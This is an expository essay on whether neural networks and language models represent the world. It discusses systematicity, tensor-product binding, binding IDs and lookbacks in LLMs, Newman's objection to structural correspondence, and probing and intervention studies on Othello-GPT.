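Churchland's regions explain combined concepts better than prototypes alone. A guppy falls inside both the pet and fish regions, so their overlap can serve as the concept of a pet fish, wherever the most typical pet fish lies. But this works only when the combination means "both". A fake diamond lies outside the diamond region. The dog and cat regions don't overlap, so overlap can't produce the thought that the dog chased the cat.

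### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made a broader argument against neural networks as a theory of how minds are organised. They accept that networks have states that represent things, but argue that only Classical theories, which explain thinking as the manipulation of symbols, require a "language of thought" in which complex representations have simpler ones as parts. In a Classical system, the thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John contain the same symbols in different places, so a system that can form one can form the other. Likewise, a rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" works for any P and Q. A network could instead have a separate unit for each whole thought, so it could represent that John loves the girl without being able to represent that the girl loves John.

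*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) sets out a dilemma for network theories. A theory that can't explain why thought is systematic is inadequate, but one that explains this by implementing a language of thought isn't an alternative to one.

The premise that human thought is systematic seems safe for examples like these, but the basic design of a symbol system isn't enough to explain it. Someone could write a symbol system whose grammar allows "John" only before "loves", so a Classical theorist has to add that human grammar lets the same symbols fill both places. The basic design of a network isn't enough either, but a network theorist can similarly add that training leads a network to treat both places alike.

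The second half of the dilemma threatens Churchland more than it threatens other network theorists, because he wanted to do without inner sentences. But a network might only approximate a language of thought, in which case it would be too strong to say that it implements one.

### Can similar meanings do the work?

Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity can't provide what a theory of meaning needs, even if we solve the earlier problem of shared axes. A theory of meaning should imply that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. They guess that a theory based on similarity would instead assign "is dead" a range of properties that resemble being dead. One such property is being in a coma on one's deathbed, so the sentence could come out true while Nixon was still alive. Requiring only rough truth doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true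 that dogs are cats.

This argument works against a theory based on similarity alone. A theory of regions can put the comatose close to the dead but outside the boundary. Similarity then matters only when we compare two people's regions. One doctor may count people as dead when the brain dies and another when the heart stops, but both will say that the comatose Nixon is alive. But a boundary settles only which cases a thinker will classify as dead. If both doctors miss Nixon's faint pulse, they will put him in the region for the dead even though he is alive. The truth conditions therefore depend on what the region stands for, which its shape alone doesn't determine.

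They next argue that similarity doesn't pass from parts to wholes. They reject the principle that anything similar to part of a phrase's meaning is also similar to part of the meaning of any longer expression containing that phrase. Their counterexample starts from "the leopard is on the mat". Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous. Yet the meaning of "cat" isn't similar to any part of the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage".

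But the sentence about the explosion doesn't contain the sentence about the leopard, so the example doesn't contradict the principle. It shows only that one thing can resemble a second, and the second a third, without the first resembling the third, if the two pairs are similar in different respects. A fixed measure of distance limits how far apart the first and third can be. If a cat is 0.2 from a lynx and a lynx is 0.3 from a leopard, the cat can't be more than 0.5 from the leopard.

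Fodor and Lepore's last argument, illustrated by their example of fake diamonds, is about explaining behaviour. If someone wants a result and believes she can get it only by doing something within her power, she will normally try to do that thing. This explanation fails if her belief and desire are about merely similar results rather than the same one. Churchland can again reply that he needs similarity only between people, since one person's belief and desire can involve the same region. But he still has to explain how one region can be involved in two different thoughts.

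### Binding by multiplication

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for activation vectors to combine without losing their arrangement. Each role in a thought, such as chaser or chased, gets its own vector. To bind an animal to a role, the network multiplies every number in the animal's vector by every number in the role's vector. This is called a tensor product, written ⊗. The network then adds up the results:

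T = dog ⊗ chaser + cat ⊗ chased

Let the chaser vector be (0.6, 0.8) and the chased vector be (0.8, −0.6). The dog vector is still (2, 1) and the cat vector is still (1, 3). The products need four units.

| Unit | Dog as chaser | Cat as chased | Dog chased cat | Cat chased dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × −0.6 = −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
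| 3 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 3 × −0.6 = −1.8 | −1.0 | 1.8 |

The two thoughts now have different vectors. To find out who did the chasing in the first one, the network weights units 1 and 2 by the chaser vector, then does the same with units 3 and 4:

2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2

3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1

The result is (2, 1), the dog's vector. The cat's vector contributes nothing because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If their dot product were 0.2 instead of zero, the network would recover the dog's vector plus a fifth of the cat's.

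The scheme also puts thoughts at sensible distances from each other. If a puppy has the vector (2, 1.2), it is 0.2 from the dog, and the thought that the puppy chased the cat is also 0.2 from the thought that the dog did. The thought that the cat chased the dog is about 3.16 from the latter. So thoughts with similar parts are close together, as Churchland would want, but the arrangement of the parts still matters. However, the number of units grows quickly. A scheme with 1,000 units for things and 10 for roles needs 10,000 units, and a thought about someone else's thought can multiply that by 10 again.

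In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a sentence physically contains its words, whereas the dog's vector doesn't occur anywhere in the total and so can't cause anything. This seems too strict, because a different chaser would have produced a different total, and a later layer with the right weights responds to the chaser alone. Their objection is stronger as a point about necessity, since Smolensky's scheme shows that a network can be systematic but not why it would have to be.

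Churchland's response is more radical. He rejects sentences as the basis of knowledge, so he can also deny that every theory of thought should start from the structure of language. Fodor and Lepore expected him to abandon the traditional questions about meaning too, and called the exchange "a pig in a poke". Churchland is right that a representation can have structure without being a sentence. A map with a dog marker behind a cat marker can represent a chase, and swapping the markers reverses it. But the system still has to attach the dog to one place and the cat to the other. An animal that watches a chase must do this too, so Churchland can't avoid the problem by rejecting sentences.

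### Binding in language models

A language model has to solve this problem whenever a text mentions several things of the same kind. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, then asked where Bob lives. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, and vector arithmetic can sometimes recover such facts. But the pairing of Bob with Thailand is new, so the model must hold it in its activations.

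Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag to the activations at each name and each country. They call these tags binding ID vectors. If f gives the contribution of a word and b the contribution of the tag, the activations at the two words of the first pair are

f(Alice) + b(first name) and f(France) + b(first country)

To answer a question about Alice, the model selects the country whose tag goes with hers. The researchers estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap tags while running LLaMA-30b, a model with about 30 billion weights. The table shows how often the model ranked the city that matched the original text highest, after correcting for its bias towards places mentioned later.

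| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags almost always made the model give each person the other's city, and swapping both restored the original pairing. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. In a harder task, a larger model had to work out where someone lived and use that to find her favourite colour. Its accuracy was 0.73 to 0.79 normally, 0.24 to 0.28 after one swap, and 0.71 to 0.77 after both. The tags therefore affect further inferences as well as recall.

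The tags can also be reused across tasks. With three pairs, tags from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, and tags from a task about who likes which fruit gave 0.80, compared with 0.33 by chance. But on a multiple-choice task, a different model attached each label directly to its option without such tags.

These results support combination, since the model can put the same name with any country. But adding tags, unlike Smolensky's scheme, works only because a language model keeps a separate activation vector for each word. If we summed all the tagged vectors into one, we would again lose track of which tag went with which word.

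The tasks also don't test the reversal that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Names always fill one role and countries the other, so "Alice lives in France" has no sensible reverse. The activations at "France" also depend partly on whether it belongs to the first or second pair. This complicates Churchland's account, because some of the distance between two points reflects which pair the country is in and has nothing to do with what France is like.

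### Looking back for the answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a longer series of steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes a container holds, or answer "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues found evidence that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the activations at "beer". When a question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model uses their marks to retrieve the mark for the first drink. It then finds the earlier word with that mark.

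To test the last step, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from another story into the original at the final point before the answer. In the original story, Carla's drink was coffee and came second. In the other story, it was tea and came first. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it consistently answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. So at those layers the activations carried something like "the first drink", and the model had not yet retrieved the drink itself. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so these rates describe how it gets answers right but don't measure how often it does.

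The same activations lead to beer in one story and tea in another, which is awkward for the idea that position in activation space fixes meaning. Churchland could say that their content is always *the first drink*, much as "the former" keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. But which drink they refer to depends on the rest of the text, and their distances from other points in the space don't determine that.

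Other stories more closely resemble the example of the dog and the cat. They state that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's, and the two characters could swap roles. Prakash and colleagues took the activations at these sentences from stories in which the relevant character could see the other's actions, and copied them into stories in which the character couldn't. At layers between 10 and 23, this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. They suspect that the model retrieves the mark of the observed character, but they couldn't establish exactly what it retrieves because their stories had only two characters.

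Order marks also become less reliable as texts get more complicated. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for things near the beginning or end of the text but was unreliable in the middle. The models also retrieved a word by using its partner (finding "Ann" through "pie" after reading "Ann loves pie") and by using a pointer directly to the word.

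This mixture doesn't fit neatly on either side of McLaughlin's dilemma. The models have reusable parts and can recombine them, but the signals that hold the parts together weaken with position, which we would not expect from the rules of a language of thought. A defender of Fodor could compare this with the limits of human memory, since people also lose track of long lists while still understanding each item. To support that comparison, experiments would need to show that a model's failures depend on how much it has to track, not on which familiar words fill which roles.

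## When does a structure inside a network represent something outside it?

A language model can bind Alice to France and use the link to answer a question about where she lives. This leaves open whether any of its states is about the country or only about the word "France". Under Churchland's domain-portrayal semantics, a space represents a domain if relations in the space mirror relations in the domain. But such mirroring is very easy to find, so philosophers have looked for a further condition.

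### Why structures match so easily

A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that some relation among the states matches some relation among the things. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a formal definition that he takes from Shea. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be states, such as activation vectors, and let V be a relation between them. Let H be a relation between things in the domain. There is a structural correspondence if some function f assigns a thing to every state, leaves nothing in the domain out, and satisfies the following condition for every pair of states:

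V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

In the earlier fruit-and-tool network, let V hold when two vectors are less than 0.5 apart. V then holds only between the apple and the plum and between the hammer and the saw. For Norway, Sweden, Spain and Portugal, let H hold when two countries share a land border. If f assigns Norway to the apple, Sweden to the plum, Spain to the hammer and Portugal to the saw, the network's activation space corresponds to a map of the borders among these four countries. Of the 24 possible one-to-one assignments, 8 produce such a correspondence.

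The same vectors mirror the seasons if we change the relation. V now holds when two vectors are more than 0.9 apart, and H holds when one season comes directly before or after the other. We pair spring with the apple, summer with the hammer, autumn with the plum and winter with the saw. Every fruit is more than 0.9 from every tool, so the vectors form a ring under V, as the seasons do under H.

The mathematician Max Newman used this kind of freedom against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that we can organise any collection of things to have any structure we like, as long as it has the right number of members. A relation can be an arbitrary list of pairs. One of Newman's examples relates one object to each of three others and leaves the remaining pairs unrelated.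 We could define such a relation in the toy network by listing the pairs apple–plum, apple–hammer and apple–saw, and the network would then mirror a manager with three employees. So if we know only that some relation among a network's states mirrors a domain, we know little more than that the network has enough states.

Newman thought that claims about structure become important once we specify the relation. When Laakso and Cottrell compared colour networks, they specified the relation as ordinary distance and paired points that came from the same colour sample. Two spaces of 627 points are very unlikely to match closely by chance under those rules.

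Churchland can't simply adopt the same rules, because he expected brains to use many different relations and denied that a state's causes determine its content. If we pair each vector with the stimulus that caused it, causes help to determine what the vector is about. If we don't, nothing in the toy space makes it represent fruits and tools rather than Scandinavia and Iberia. *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, our knowledge of the world amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, that knowledge is far from trivial, because it singles out the structure of the relations between things, but not the things themselves. Even on the second reading, we couldn't tell from structure alone what a network's states are about.

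### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem when they try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They write down the algorithm's steps and guess which part of the network's activations holds the result of each one. Then, as Prakash and colleagues did with their stories, they copy that part from one run into another. They measure how well the algorithm fits by the share of these swaps that change the output as the algorithm predicts.

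The result of a step rarely occupies a neat set of units. Researchers therefore transform the activation vector with an "alignment map", swap some of the transformed coordinates, and reverse the transformation. The map is usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, provided that five assumptions hold:

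- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation vector.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Because every input has its own vector, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify which input the network received. After a swap, it can then produce a vector that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. In such a case, the map itself computes the algorithm's output. Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting.

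They also tested small language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm fitted perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. With a linear map, it came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

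However, the non-linear map failed when tested on names outside its training data. Newman's lists have the same weakness, because a list of pairs has no implications for a fifth vector, whereas "less than 0.5 apart" does. If a simple map chosen in advance also works for new cases, it is reasonable to think that the structure belongs to the network, although the structure might still not represent anything.

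### The rat's map

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) points out that cognitive scientists postulate representations to explain how a system performs a task. This suggests a way to exclude correspondences that play no part in the performance. Shea and the philosophers Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski hold that a structure represents something only if the system exploits the correspondence between them, meaning that it uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success.

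A favourite example comes from the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. Each of its place cells fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of a familiar area. Cells for neighbouring places needn't be neighbours in the brain, but they tend to activate each other, and this co-activation mirrors how near the places are to each other.

Before a rat runs along a path, its place cells can fire in the order they will fire during the run. Shea supposes that this helps rats choose short routes. Imagine that one route to some food activates cells A, B, C and D, while another activates A, E, F, G, H and D. If another part of the brain responds to the length of each sequence, the rat can choose the shorter route before it moves. This gets it to the food sooner only because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are near each other. If we rewired the cells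 so that A activated D directly, the rat might set off on a short cut that didn't exist.

The rewiring illustrates a test that Artiga draws from Shea and from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski. If strengthening a correspondence makes a system more successful and weakening it makes the system less successful, we have evidence that the system exploits the correspondence. The primary visual cortex might fail this test, although it looks more like a map than the hippocampus does. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but perhaps only because short connections use less energy. If so, moving some cells while preserving their connections and responses wouldn't affect how well the animal sees.

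Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides exploitation into two requirements. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal relation. In an example of Shea's, slight differences in the colour of neurons might mirror something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The second, success relevance, requires the match with this particular domain to help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between activation vectors in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its activation vectors, their match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

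Distance in the toy network fails the first requirement. The output unit signals "fruit" whenever the total is above 0.5, so we could move the plum's vector much further from the apple's without changing any output, as long as it stayed on the same side of the boundary. Artiga makes a related complaint about Churchland's networks. They mirror their domains and are useful, but it has not been shown that they would do worse if we weakened the match between relations and changed nothing else.

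### The octopus and the coconut

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system with access only to text can't learn what words mean. As Williams retells it, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it breaks the connection and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its answers may seem sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and can't connect them with the signal "coconut".

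The argument is strongest if a state can be about coconuts only through a causal or informational link with them. Some philosophers, including Anders Søgaard, appeal to structure instead. If relations among the octopus's internal states mirror relations among coconuts, palms and beaches, perhaps those states represent them.

But the messages have a structure too. People mention coconuts near palms partly because coconuts grow on palms, so an internal structure that mirrors the messages will also mirror the islands to some extent. The octopus might succeed entirely because its internal structure matches the messages, and the match with the islands would then be a side effect. Williams raises the same doubt about findings that activations in language models mirror colours, places and dates.

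### Adding a vector to get a capital

Relations between countries and their capitals provide a more detailed test. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that simple word vectors support sums such as Paris − France + Italy = Rome. In the formal definition, V(x, y) holds when y is close to x + o, where o is the same vector for every pair, and H holds between a country and its capital.

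Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar in GPT2-Medium, a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers. Each layer updates a running activation vector by adding other vectors to it. For one kind of component, the feed-forward network, the update is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + oᵢ

where xᵢ is the running vector and oᵢ is what the component adds. The researchers converted the running vector into a prediction after each layer. When they asked for the capital of Poland, having given one other country as an example, the top prediction was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. They saved the vector that the feed-forward network had added at layer 19.

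They then gave the model a prompt that repeated the nonsense pattern "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". The prompt had nothing to do with capitals, and the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of several late layers with the saved vector, the top prediction became "Beijing".

Overall, the procedure worked much less well than in this example. The correct capital became the top prediction in 21.3 per cent of cases, although its average rank improved from about 10th to about 3rd. In about 37 per cent of cases the vector had no real effect, and the country's name usually remained the top prediction. Occasionally the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of a country–capital vector changing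 how GPT-J continues ordinary prose. In one, GPT-J originally continued a sentence about travelling to Italy by recommending Florence, but it recommended Rome when the vector was added.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT2-Medium only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, for example because people rarely mention those countries. If so, the structure has gaps for countries that people seldom write about.

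The experiment provides some evidence of causal sensitivity. One vector can work for several countries only if the model arranges countries and capitals in a similar way, and if later layers respond to the position of the sum. Williams goes further and suggests that the model might compute the offset from France to Paris and then apply it to Poland, but he admits this is speculative. Merullo and colleagues did not identify a component that compares two points, the way some part of the rat's brain would have to compare two routes. They also found that the model didn't rely on vector addition when the prompt already contained the answer, or for relations that aren't one-to-one.

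### If Poland moved its capital

Success relevance depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that nobody has retrained gives the same answer, which is wrong if its task is to answer questions truly but right if its task is to predict what people write.

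The choice of task affects what the model's states could be about. A match between the states and real capitals can explain why the model gives true answers, while a match with how people use the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" can explain why it predicts text well. As long as Warsaw remains the capital, both matches hold and both tasks require the same answer, so we can't tell from the activations which of the two the states are about.

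Williams doesn't want whoever is describing the model to choose the task, so he adapts an idea from Shea, who looks at why a system came to have its present dispositions. Frogs snap at small black flying things, and they have kept this disposition because such things are often flies, which are nutritious. A frog therefore succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches some other small black object, even though it snaps at both.

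For a language model, the relevant history is its training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word, so training favours a falsehood if it is the most common continuation. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to predict text, so "Warsaw" would remain a successful answer after the move.

A model trained to predict words may still represent the world as well as text. To continue a passage by a character who is bad at geography, it might first retrieve the real capital and then adjust its answer to suit the character. The match between the model's internal structure and the world would then help to explain its success at predicting words.

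Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a pre-trained model relies on actual capitals or on common word pairs. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so researchers could alter a layer's geometry to match either the word pairs or the capitals. If the model relies on actual capitals, matching them should improve its predictions more than matching the word pairs does, in at least one layer. Chen and colleagues did part of this in an experiment on the locations of cities, but they altered only the match with real geography and measured whether answers were true, not whether they were probable.

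The proposed experiment would distinguish a model that represents real capitals from one that represents crude word pairings. It would be less able to distinguish real capitals from what people write about capitals, since sentences about Australia's capital mostly name Canberra, correctly. A model that had mapped only such sentences could pass the test. What people write differs from the facts when writers are generally mistaken or out of date, as in the Polish example, and researchers would need many cases of that kind to tell which of the two a model represents.

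### What human feedback adds

Developers further train many language models using people's judgements. Raters see pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score new responses. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Williams argues that this changes the task. Raters may have instructions to prefer honest answers, so a false answer can lose because it is false. Truth then becomes part of why the model has its present dispositions, and answering "Warsaw" would be a failure if Poland had moved its capital. He also thinks we have more reason to expect such models to develop internal structures whose function is to match the world.

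But raters reward what they believe to be true. If they hadn't heard about the move, they would prefer "Warsaw" too, and the reward model would learn this preference. The frog's feedback is more direct, because a fly nourishes the frog whatever anyone thinks. Williams could reply that the raters' beliefs are about Poland, and that facts about Poland usually cause them. This reply is good for subjects that raters know well or can check, but weaker for obscure ones, where raters may score a confident mistake higher than a correct answer that is cautiously worded.

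If Williams is right, content can also change while the geometry stays the same. Suppose feedback training leaves a model's arrangement of countries and capitals unchanged but gives the model the task of answering truly. The arrangement could have helped the model succeed before because it matched people's writing, and could help now because it matches the world. Churchland can't accept this if he holds that relative position alone determines content.

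### Doubts about structural representation

Some philosophers doubt that exploiting a structure is what makes something a representation. According to Artiga, several critics, including Marco Facchin, argue that simple detectors meet this requirement. A cricket may have a cell that switches on when it detects a hunting bat's ultrasound. The cell's on and off states correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, a relation between their firing rates corresponds to a relation between sound frequencies, and the cricket escapes because the states match the sounds. If this is enough for a structural representation, a thermostat probably has one too.

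Artiga thinks the critics and their opponents mean different things by "exploitation". He describes five readings, each adding a requirement to the previous one.

| Requirement | Example that meets it |
|---|---|
| Individual states match things, thanks to a structural correspondence, and this explains success | A cricket's ultrasound detector |
| The system also uses relations between states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
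| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in step to mark features of one object |
| The system performs varied mathematical operations on its states | A bee that compares its view with a remembered one |
| The process can run without current input from the world | A rat planning a route with its place cells |

The cricket doesn't meet the second requirement. If its cell fired 100 times as fast when on as when off, rather than, say, 50 times, the cricket would escape just as often, as long as the cell still switched on at the right moments. By contrast, a bee that links yellow with nectar succeeds because the link between its states matches a lasting link between flower colour and food. If a child painted a garden's flowers pink, bees that learned to look for pink there would do worse once the paint came off.

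This answers the critics' example, but Artiga has two further worries. The first is that the added features alone may be what makes something a representation. A rat's ability to plan a route that it isn't yet following looks representational in itself. Since a simple detector also relies on a structural correspondence, he asks why we should think the correspondence is what makes the rat's case representational. The second is that the features don't naturally belong together. For instance, a body clock can keep time for days without light, so it works without current input, but it may be no more than a detector.

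The first worry seems overstated, because activating place cells in advance wouldn't help the rat plan if their co-activation didn't mirror the layout of the area. Artiga accepts that structural correspondences help to explain success, and questions only whether they are what makes a state a representation. He sets aside whether they determine its content. We could therefore agree with him about the rat and still use Williams's two requirements to ask whether a language model's states, if they represent anything, represent countries or words.

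### Information and inference

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, starts from information. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. It carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. He measures information with the formula

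I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is how unpredictable X is, and H(X | Y) is how unpredictable it remains once we know Y. Suppose that half of all prompts mention Poland, and that one unit is on for exactly those prompts. Its state has an unpredictability of 1 bit, which falls to zero once we know whether the prompt mentions Poland, so the unit carries 1 bit of information.

The unit carries just as much information about whether the prompt contains the word "Poland", if people always use that word to mention the country. Yetman's other conditions might help separate the two, but he deliberately takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only text. His account also overlaps with structural accounts, because he counts structural correspondence as one way a state can carry information.

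He rejects Shea's link between representation and success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto misaligned with the compass and ignores half of its directions will reliably get lost, but she is still using a map of Toronto. This is a good objection to any theory that requires success on every occasion. A theory based on past success can answer it, because the map was useful to other people and a cartographer made it to represent Toronto. A network that had always failed would have neither kind of history, and it would be much less clear what its states were about.

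Another family of theories explains content by role in inference. On these theories, a state is about Warsaw because of the inferences it takes part in, such as the one from "Anna lives in Warsaw" to "Anna lives in Poland". Language models make many transitions like this, and they don't need to have seen Warsaw to make them. But two systems that differ in their beliefs will differ in some of their inferences, which raises again Fodor and Lepore's question of when two thinkers share a concept.

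A pattern of inferences is also a structure, so Newman's argument applies to it. A novelist could invent a country whose capital, rivers and history were related in the same ways as Poland's. Every inference about one country would then have a counterpart for the other, but only the thoughts about Poland would be about a real place. Some defenders of these theories therefore include perception and action in a state's role. Thoughts about Warsaw, for example, can lead someone to take a train there, while the octopus has no such connection with the islands.

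## Does a network trained on moves build a map of the board or the city?

Nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a text about Poland, so it is hard to tell whether a language model's states match the world or only the text. Board games and street grids are simple enough that researchers can train a network only on sequences of moves, work out the true position after each move, and compare it with the network's activations. They can then check whether the activations correspond to the position, whether the network uses that correspondence, and how much of the board or city it covers.

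### Othello from a list of moves

Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

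Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square except the central four. It never received the rules, the colours or a picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that B4 is next to C4. One version was trained on about 112,000 tournament games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

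The network's top-rated move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time after training on random games and 5.17 per cent after training on tournament games, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

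They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer of their own, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes were therefore not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

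### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes were up to 99.6 per cent accurate when they classified each square as the current player's ("mine"), the opponent's ("yours") or empty. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were only about 75 per cent accurate.

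A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose the network's activations contain m and t along two directions. A linear probe for black has to find weights that make

w₁m + w₂t + b

positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two white cases require w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which gives b < 0. No weights can satisfy both, although a probe with a hidden layer can solve the problem easily.

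The 75 per cent score also makes sense. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

With hindsight, we might have expected the network to ignore colour, because if we swapped the colours of all the discs and gave the other player the turn, the same moves would be legal. *The current player's disc* therefore describes the content of these states more accurately than *black disc*, and Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against projecting their own categories onto a network.

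### Changing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues altered it. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black, then let the network continue. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unaltered activations and would otherwise partly undo the change. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted how many legal moves were missing and how many illegal ones were included.

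There were 0.12 errors per case on average, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs and at most 6 per cent of cases contained any error. The average was 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler intervention. They added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer, which left 0.10 errors per case. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors per case.

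This is good evidence that the network uses the correspondence between its activations and the board. When the activations are edited to represent a different board, the network predicts moves that are legal on that board but may be illegal on the real one, so breaking the correspondence worsens its performance.

It is less clear that the network has the kind of map Churchland described, in which distances carry the content. The directions could work as 64 separate labels, but they might also make the activation space a map of possible boards. Suppose that changing the owner of any one disc moves the activation vector by the same distance ℓ, and that the directions for different squares are perpendicular. Two boards that differ in the owners of k discs would then be ℓ√k apart, so the distance would grow with the number of differences. The editing experiments test the directions but not these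 distances.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to rely heavily on rules for particular squares, rather than the general procedure a programmer would probably write, which would check every line from the new disc and flip the discs trapped along it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a unit that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong unless other units correct it.

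Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units.

They also switched off the units whose rules matched a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with the pattern, but in only 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore describe something the network uses. But in about two-thirds of the positions with the pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the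 network must have other ways of recognising that the move is legal.

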